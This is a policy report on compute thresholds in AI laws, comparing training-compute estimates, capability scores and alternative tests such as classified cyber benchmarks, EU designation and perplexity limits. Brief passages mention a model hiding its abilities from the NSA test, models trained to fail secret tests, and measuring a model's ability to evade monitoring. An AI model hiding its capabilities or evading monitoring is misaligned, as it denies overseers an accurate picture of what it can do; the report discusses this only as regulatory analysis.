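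A later table from Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 above 10^26 and gives no figure for Claude Opus 4. Those first three are probably the models that CSIS counted in May 2026. Epoch AI first estimated GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, then raised the estimate sixfold to 3.8 × 10^26, which put the model above the American threshold.

### How the estimates are made

For nine of the 33 models, Epoch AI had fairly good information, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and how long they ran. For others, it worked from remarks about cost. For example, Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, from which Epoch AI estimated its training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

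Where developers had disclosed even less, Epoch AI often inferred compute from test scores. It fitted a curve to models whose compute and scores it knew, then used the curve to estimate other models' compute from their scores. To check the method, it hid the compute of known models and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had taken 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the European threshold of 10^25, but the method put it above the threshold at 1.5 × 10^25.

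Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure. They include OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the video generators Sora and Veo, which Epoch AI listed because of their quality and their developers' resources.

This helps to explain why published counts conflict. CSIS counted about 18 models above 10^25 as of May 2026, far fewer than Epoch AI had listed a year earlier. In the later table, Epoch AI gives no compute figure for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro. It had once placed all three above 10^25 based on their test scores. Anyone who counted only models with a compute figure would have found fewer above the threshold, even while developers were training more. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold in the following months.

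Even when a model has a compute estimate, the uncertainty is large. Epoch AI grades its estimates as "confident" (within a factor of 3), "likely" (within a factor of 10) or "speculative" (within a factor of 30). It grades Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 as likely and Grok 4 as speculative. Grok 4's estimated 5.0 × 10^26 could therefore be as low as 1.7 × 10^25. The low estimates for the other two are also under 10^26, so none of the three is certain to meet the American definition.

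### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each threshold would cover by the end of 2028. They projected the total compute developers would use for training, then divided it among models of different sizes based on the pattern of earlier years. Epoch AI took a similar approach a month later in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then estimated how many other models would come close to that size.

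| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent intervals, while Epoch AI's come from a cautious and an aggressive scenario. Epoch AI counted only notable models, such as those that set records or attracted many users. In both forecasts, the number of newly covered models rises every year.

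Outsiders have so far identified fewer models above 10^26 than Epoch AI forecast. It expected about ten by 2026, but CSIS could find only three in May of that year, and Crowell & Moring still wrote of "only a handful" in July. According to Epoch AI, frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, yet in September 2026 the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released fourteen months earlier. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 by then.

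Secrecy accounts for at least part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the leading models of early 2026. Some of them may well have exceeded 10^26, so the forecasts could still be right. But one argument for using a compute threshold was that outsiders could check it, and they can now do little more than guess the compute used for the most capable models.

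Developers may also be putting more of their compute into other work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at close to $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a researcher says companies use a lot of their compute on experiments to find the best training methods before starting a long run. Those experiments can make the final model much better, but the EU does not count them toward the model's compute total.

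Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that rises with the largest training run. They estimate that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest one trained so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Because that number would grow little, a regulator could plan its staffing around it. With Grok 4 as the largest known model, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, between the European threshold of 10^25 and the American one of 10^26.

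A moving threshold is hard to apply because somebody must know the size of the largest training run. A developer planning a new model would need that figure too, but its rivals now keep their own figures secret. The threshold would also rise over time, so a new model could fall outside the law despite being more capable than older models that the law had covered.

### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for compute thresholds. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. More people will also come to rely on a more capable model, so its failures would do more harm. Compute is thus a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

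They accepted that this makes compute a crude measure of danger, so they proposed a limited role for it. Regulators should use it to choose which models to examine and to make companies spend money on understanding the risks. The safeguards a model needs should then depend on tests of the model itself. A government could require some precautions based on compute alone, provided that it could lift them once they proved unnecessary.

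Heim and Koessler also thought a compute threshold would be hard to evade, because a developer that used less compute with the same design and training method would get a weaker and therefore less risky model. They expected better algorithms to loosen the link between compute and capability, but thought the change might be gradual.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker took the opposite view in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that people overestimated how well they could predict which abilities would appear at which scale. As a result, she argued, a threshold could become obsolete soon after a legislature adopted it. Heim and Koessler agreed that some of these challenges were real, but replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to what thresholds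 were for and had described the existing rules inaccurately.

Both sides accepted that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and that its link to risk would weaken. They disagreed about how fast it would weaken and whether a rough filter was still worth having. There is now some evidence on how fast the link weakens.

### More capability from less training compute

Epoch AI's later table lists each model's estimated training compute and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by roughly eight points on the index.

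| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
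| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

OpenAI appears to have trained GPT-5 with about a sixth of the compute it had used for GPT-4.5 six months earlier, yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher. If these estimates are right, GPT-4.5 exceeded the American threshold but the more capable GPT-5 did not. The GPT-5 compute estimate is speculative, though. If it could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from below the European threshold to far above the American one.

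DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 make a more reliable comparison. They came out within weeks of each other and scored about the same, although Grok 3 used roughly 100 times as much compute. If Epoch AI's estimates were off by their full margins of error, too low for R1 and too high for Grok 3, R1 would have used about 10^25 operations and Grok 3 about 3.5 × 10^25, still more than three times as many.

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about as well as Grok 4 with less than an eightieth of the estimated compute. Their margins of error overlap almost completely. Transformer reported that evaluators had not found Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people attributed this to xAI lacking its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

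Several changes in how developers build models have weakened the link, and the public figures do not allow a clean separation of their effects.

Better algorithms and designs have reduced the compute needed to reach a given score. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024 with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, seven points above the first GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the compute. Part of the saving comes from designs that use only some of the parameters on each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, and took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Using all the parameters on every token of the same data would have taken about 5 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold.

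DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, largely with reinforcement learning. The score rose from 133 to 140, while total compute rose by only about 6 percent, from 3.3 to 3.5 × 10^24. Qwen3-235B gained six points between its April and July 2025 versions, and Epoch AI lists the same compute for both. In 2024, Heim and Koessler had recommended leaving later training out of the count, partly because it usually added about 1 percent to the pre-training total and at most 14 percent in the cases they knew of. Because later training usually adds so little compute, a model can become much more capable and stay on the same side of a threshold, whether or not the law counts the extra compute.

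Models such as R1 and OpenAI's o1 use extra compute at the time of use because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it needs about 2 × 10^16 more. These operations don't count as training compute, so a user can get better answers from a model without changing its legal status. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably built on a model at least as good as GPT-4o. o1 scored 143, while GPT-4o scored 129. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both contributed to that difference, because the training teaches the model to use the extra time well.

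Heim and Koessler cited earlier estimates that improvements made after pre-training could raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. On that basis, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like an unimproved model trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The upper part of that range exceeds the American threshold.

Distillation, or training on a larger model's outputs, may help explain why some small models do so well. Epoch AI believes OpenAI's o3 exceeded 10^25 and the much smaller o4-mini probably did not, yet both scored 147. OpenAI has not published enough about o4-mini's training to show how much distillation contributed. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn count distillation among the reasons models below a threshold can pose risks similar to those of models above it.

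Hooker's prediction about the speed of change has held up better. Within about two years of the EU AI Act's adoption, developers had released models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that outscored every model available when negotiators chose that threshold. In a 2025 study for the Commission's research center, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, and that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

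Evading the thresholds also looks easier than it did in 2024. Heim and Koessler's argument still applies to a developer that changes only the amount of compute. But a developer that also improves its methods can use less compute and still raise capability, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that thresholds will lead developers to choose designs that need less compute, or to stop training early and release a worse model. Saving money is a far stronger reason to use less compute than avoiding a duty to publish a safety plan, so the laws have probably had little influence on these choices so far.

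### Covering too many models and missing dangerous ones

A threshold can fail by covering models that pose no unusual danger or by missing models that do. Suppose a legislature in early 2026 wanted to cover every model that scored at least 145 on Epoch AI's index. Four of the nine models in the table above scored that high: Grok 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

| Threshold | Models covered that score at least 145 | Models covered that score less | Models missed that score at least 145 |
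|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Grok 4, GPT-5 | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 3, GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 |
| 10^26 | Grok 4 | Grok 3, GPT-4.5 | GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 |

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 removes GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, which the legislature did not want to cover. It also removes GPT-5, which has the highest score in the table. A higher threshold cannot cover any model that the lower one missed, so it cannot reduce the number of dangerous models left out.

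To cover Kimi K2.5, the threshold would have to be lowered to below 5.8 × 10^24. The law would then also cover two models from 2024, Llama 3-70B (7.9 × 10^24, with a score of 123) and Qwen2.5-72B (7.8 × 10^24, with a score of 129). Covering DeepSeek-V3.2 as well would require an even lower threshold. No threshold can separate the four models from the rest, because GPT-4 took more compute to train than Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored at least 20 points lower than either.

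The 145 cutoff is only an illustration, and the compute estimates could be wrong. Epoch AI rates its figures for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as "likely", so either model could be above 10^25. The European total might also be higher than Epoch AI's if the developers generated a lot of private training data.

Covering too many models costs developers money and takes up regulators' time. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because they thought the lower number would cover too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 does include older models, such as Inflection-2 from 2023 and the first Mistral Large from early 2024, neither of which was near the frontier by then. The developer of such a model can contest its classification in Europe, but not in the American states.

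Missing a dangerous model could be much more serious than regulating a harmless one, and it is harder to notice. A company that has to comply unnecessarily will complain to the regulator, but the developer of a model just below the threshold has no reason to draw attention to it. The Commission can still add such a model to the systemic-risk category. The state laws give officials no similar power, and Newsom's complaint about small but dangerous models when he vetoed SB 1047 also applies to these laws.

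### Capability and danger

A high score on general benchmarks does not make a model dangerous, and some dangerous abilities may come from specialized models that would score badly on Epoch AI's index or could not take its tests. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 and found none that developers had disclosed, so all known models trained specifically on biological data fall below both general thresholds.

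How dangerous a model is also depends on who controls access to it. Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K2.5, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, remove its safeguards or train it further. OpenAI, by contrast, can monitor how people use GPT-5 and block users. For some kinds of misuse, an open model could be more dangerous than a closed one with slightly higher scores, and training compute doesn't indicate whether a model is open or closed.

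In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. No compute figure for GLM-5.3 is public, but Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai's GLM-4.7, from December 2025, was trained with 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold. If Z.ai still trains at a similar scale, models that the laws don't cover now match the offensive cyber skills of covered models within about half a year.

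Surveys have not yet detected an increase in harm from more capable models. Epoch AI polled American adults in June and September 2026 and found no increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. However, three months is a short time, and a survey of the general public would miss a rare attack on a power grid or a hospital.

Erben and colleagues ask whether a threshold is meant to identify the first models to reach a new level of capability, so that regulators can learn what is coming, or to cover every model at that level. Compute suits the first purpose better. The companies that spend the most on compute still lead, and since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. If society uses those months to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws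 that the leading models find, a later model with the same abilities may do less damage. On that view, the threshold should rise as the frontier advances, and Erben and colleagues suggest aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

To cover every model at a given level of capability, the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve, and the number of covered models would grow quickly. The American state laws use 10^26 for something closer to covering only the most advanced models, but they don't automatically raise the number as training runs grow. They also depend on the most advanced models being the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-5 was probably an exception in August 2025, and developers have disclosed so little since then that nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the leading models of 2026 are exceptions too.

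## What tests other than compute and money have been tried or proposed?

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which selects AI models by what they can do and has no compute threshold or revenue test. It relies on classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", which would include finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models".

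*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis by the think tank Center for American Progress, traces the order to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. Officials could have learned little about those abilities from a compute total, which does not indicate what a model is good at.

### The NSA's classified test

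Section 3 of the order, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified benchmarks for cyber capability and a threshold for coverage.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold.
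3. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.
4. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners.

The wording leaves slightly unclear whether the director only sets the general threshold or also decides the status of each model. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that either way an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

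The process is formally voluntary. The order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for new models, and it sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part.

Under the order, a developer can learn much less in advance about its legal position than it could under a compute threshold. With a 10^26 threshold, it can work out that position before it buys any chips. The order lets it ask about an unfinished model, but officials need something to test, and the developer cannot run the classified benchmarks itself. The order directs officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also classified, so an engineer without a security clearance may be unable to find out how close a model is to it.

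### After the August deadline

A White House official said on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

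The administration did not publish the framework. Many observers had expected to see the details, because the order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the text was still unavailable. That had not changed by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know.

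The available information comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), several of them describe a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. They said the framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. The NSA's benchmarks may define them precisely in secret, but a company that has only the framework could not apply the test to its own model.

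The order itself does not distinguish between open and closed models. Leaving open models out is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall downloaded weights, which makes a review before release more valuable for an open model. Nolan notes that the exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American review would probably not have reached those anyway, since Chinese developers have little reason to take part.

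Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release instead of early versions. This makes the results more reliable, because a model can improve a lot in the last stages of training. But a company may then have used a powerful model internally for months before the government examines it. During the review, the framework reportedly limits employees' access to the model and requires detailed logs of who uses it.

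Critics doubt that participation is really voluntary. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. It points out that on June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. OpenAI released the model broadly in July, after the administration approved the launch.

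Both episodes took place before the framework was finished, so they reveal little about how the NSA's test works. They do support the view that refusing to cooperate would be risky for a developer. They also show that the government could restrict particular models without a published rule for which ones qualified.

The advocacy group ARI objected to the secrecy, arguing that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, also objected, and expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work publicly. Under her bill, a company could at least calculate whether its model was covered.

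### The EU's power to add models

The EU AI Act combines its 10^25 presumption with a second route into the systemic-risk category. Under Articles 51 and 52, the Commission can designate a model that has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, however little compute went into it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

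- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
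- the number of registered end-users

The first three items measure what went into a model, so they would seldom justify designating one below the compute threshold. Benchmark results could justify it. For example, the Commission could cite Kimi K2.5's score on Epoch AI's index if it wanted to designate that model. The mention of biological sequences also gives the Commission a basis for examining specialized biology models.

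The Act does not say how much weight each item carries or how many a model must meet. This lets the Commission respond to a kind of model that nobody foresaw in 2023, but a developer below 10^25 cannot be sure that the Commission will not designate its model. A developer that objects to a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons.

A designation should be easy to confirm, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Secondary reports that the Commission has designated particular models are doubtful unless they are based on that list or a published decision. Some of their writers may be confusing designation with the ordinary route, in which a model above the 10^25 threshold enters the category without a Commission decision.

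### Measuring capability and reach

Of the criteria in Annex XIII, high-impact capabilities and reach are the most useful supplements to the compute threshold, but both are hard to measure. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has commissioned studies on each.

A capability score depends partly on how the tester runs the test. A model usually does better with more time to reason, and software tools may let it solve problems it otherwise could not. Two competent laboratories could therefore put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold. Benchmarks also stop separating the leading models once most of them score near the maximum. A regulator then has to choose new tests and decide which new scores correspond to the old ones.

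Comparing a model with "the most advanced models" is also difficult because the most advanced models keep changing. A model that matched them when the Commission opened a case might have fallen behind by the time the Commission reached a decision.

Reach is measured by counting users, but the count depends on who qualifies as a user. If a developer licenses its model to one software company, which builds it into a product for 50,000 European businesses, the developer has either one registered business user or 50,000, depending on whether its customer's customers are included. Users of open-weight models are even harder to count, because anyone can download a model such as Kimi K2.5 and run it without registering. A download count would miss copies that people pass on and include many that nobody uses.

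Even a perfect count of users would measure a model's reach, not its capability. Wide reach is a sensible reason to add a model to the EU's category, because a single flaw in a mediocre model used by 10,000 businesses could do widespread damage. But having few users is a poor reason to leave one out, since a model with strong hacking abilities could be dangerous in the hands of a single user.

### Precursor traits

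Some proposals use a test to decide what developers may build at all. A 2026 bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and systems that have listed "precursor" traits.

A list of traits can target a danger more directly than a compute threshold, and it would apply equally to a system trained with little compute. A developer knows in advance about features it designs on purpose, but other abilities can emerge during training and are found only by testing. That is a serious problem for a ban, because a developer could break the law before it had any way of knowing. Prosecutors and companies would also have to agree on when a trait is present, which is harder than agreeing on whether a given compute figure exceeds 10^26.

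### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

During pre-training, a model repeatedly estimates the probability of each possible next token. Its loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next:

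L = −(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T]

T is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is e^L, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to a uniform choice between two tokens each time.

Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. The limits would be a voluntary industry standard for slowing development, but a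 legislature could use the same measurements to decide which models a law covers.

Measuring perplexity corrects one of the main faults of a compute threshold. If a developer finds a better algorithm and reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model's perplexity stays the same even though its compute total falls. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

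The log-perplexity figures OpenAI published for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, show how much that could matter. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.7 would take eight years at the earlier rate and little more than one at the later rate.

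### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Most importantly, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training and now accounts for much of what models can do.

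oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability index in the table is Anthropic's, so its scores differ from those of Epoch AI.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

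Perplexity accounts for better pre-training algorithms but, like compute, it largely misses the gains from later training. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Compute thresholds have a similar problem, since GPT-4.5 took far more compute than the more capable GPT-5.

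Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the number by choosing different training data or a different test format. OpenAI, for example, measures perplexity on code from its own codebase. To stay within a limit on that test, a developer could put less code into pre-training, which would raise its loss, and teach the model to program afterwards. The third objection is that a limit would encourage such a shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

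Companies are hard to compare even if they are all honest. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its loss per token is 0.69, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but the companies would still need a common test text. At present each tests on its own code, so only the trends are comparable.

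According to oaoage, Kaplan would combine several shared measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Four points of comparison

SB 53's criteria for updating its definitions are early determination, simplicity and outside verification. They don't include how easily a developer could game a test or how well the test tracks danger.

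| Test | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Can developers game it? | Does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, closely | Roughly, if they know what hardware the developer used | Yes, by leaving items out of the total | Loosely, and less well than in 2023 |
| NSA's cyber benchmarks | No | No | Yes, if a model hides its abilities, but secret questions are hard to prepare for | Directly for hacking, not for other dangers |
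| EU designation | Only in part | In part, from public benchmarks and published decisions | With difficulty, since it uses several criteria | Potentially well, depending on the Commission's judgment |
| Precursor traits | Only for traits that developers design on purpose | Only with access to the system | Yes, by disputing what a trait means | Depends on the list |
| Perplexity | Roughly, by extrapolating from smaller models | Not without a shared test text | Yes, through the choice of training data | Tracks general ability, but misses later training |

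Tests that are hard to game tend to be hard to check, because their material has to stay secret. If the NSA published its questions, developers could train models on the answers, or train them to fail. OpenAI's test text has the same problem, because a model that has already seen the text will predict it too well. One compromise is to give the secret material to an independent body that tests every company's models and publishes the scores. The NSA could test every company's models, but it has not published any results.

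How early a developer needs to know whether a model is covered depends on the duty. A 30-day review before release needs only a finished model, so the NSA's test comes soon enough. It would come too late for SB 53, which applies to developers that have begun to train a frontier model. A legislature that replaced 10^26 with a capability test would have to drop duties that apply during training or find a way to predict the test result. A test based on company spending could also be applied early, but it would be less closely tied to what any particular model can do.

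Heim and Koessler would apply a compute filter first and test capabilities later, which gives developers early notice and limits expensive testing to a manageable number of models. But the filter excludes capable models trained with little compute, so they go untested. A power like the Commission's can bring them back in, though officials may have to find them first. Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, so a developer below 10^25 may have to report that its model matches the most advanced ones. However, the law presumes such capabilities only above the threshold, so a developer below it has to judge for itself whether its model has them.

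## Who can change the numbers, and what has happened when they tried?

Among the laws already passed, only the EU AI Act clearly lets a regulator change the compute threshold without new legislation. In California, a state department recommends changes, but the legislature must enact them. New York and Illinois put 10^26 in their statutes, so changing it there would probably take a new bill. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the number but not lower it.

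### The Commission's power over 10^25

Under Article 51(3), the European Commission "shall" amend the Act's thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, according to its *Article 51* page. This duty is weak because the article sets no schedule and leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary.

The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons to change the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while better hardware is a reason to raise it because large training runs become cheaper. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim as continuing to single out the most advanced models. As long as frontier developers keep using more compute, that aim is a reason to raise the threshold.

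By the same procedure, the Commission can supplement the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities, so it could also make the category depend less on compute. The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the steps:

1. The Commission consults experts whom the member states have designated.
2. It adopts the delegated act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council at the same time.
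3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. Under the EU treaties, blocking one takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. If the Commission notified both institutions of a new threshold on January 15, 2027, the change could normally take effect in mid-April, or in mid-July if either asked for more time.

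The Commission holds this power for five years from August 1, 2024. It renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the period ends. Either can revoke the power at any time, but that would not undo any threshold changes the Commission had already made.

### What the states left to their legislatures

California's Department of Technology must make recommendations under SB 53 by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The department must assess the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. It can therefore recommend raising or lowering the revenue threshold as well as the compute threshold.

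The legislature does not have to follow the advice. Most California statutes take effect on the January 1 after they pass, so even if legislators acted on the first recommendations in 2027, the new number would probably not apply until 2028.

California's drafters had twice planned to give officials more power than this. *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from January 1, 2027. Earlier drafts of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that the department's yearly report replaced that power.

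SB 53 leaves California without any official who can respond quickly if the threshold stops working. There was a reasonable case for taking the power to change the threshold away from the Attorney General, who also brings lawsuits under SB 53 and would have decided both whom to regulate and whom to sue. But that was a reason to give the power to a different agency, as SB 1047 had done.

New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the RAISE Act. The office can adopt rules to implement the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes its rulemaking authority as broad. But the 10^26 figure is in the statute's definition of a frontier model. American agencies generally cannot use rules to rewrite a statute's definitions, so the legislature would probably have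 to change the number.

New York's office may still be able to influence which models the law covers by making rules about how to count compute. The law's definition does not mention synthetic data, for example, so the office could decide that the compute used to generate it counts. The European Commission could have a similar effect by revising its counting guidelines, which it could do without the consent of Parliament or the Council. A court could overrule either regulator if its counting rule departed too far from the law.

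Illinois also wrote 10^26 into its statutory definition, so only the General Assembly can change it unless an agency has express power to do so.

### A power to raise but not to lower

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft, relied on advice, as California does, with recommendations due every year from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, would instead let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security change the thresholds by regulation. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary.

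Section 3(f) of the bill, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, lets the Under Secretary increase the compute threshold and the revenue and spending amounts but gives no power to reduce them. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and the reasons for it. A change would go through the usual federal process of public notice and comment. It could take effect no earlier than 180 days after final publication and would apply only to obligations that arose from then on.

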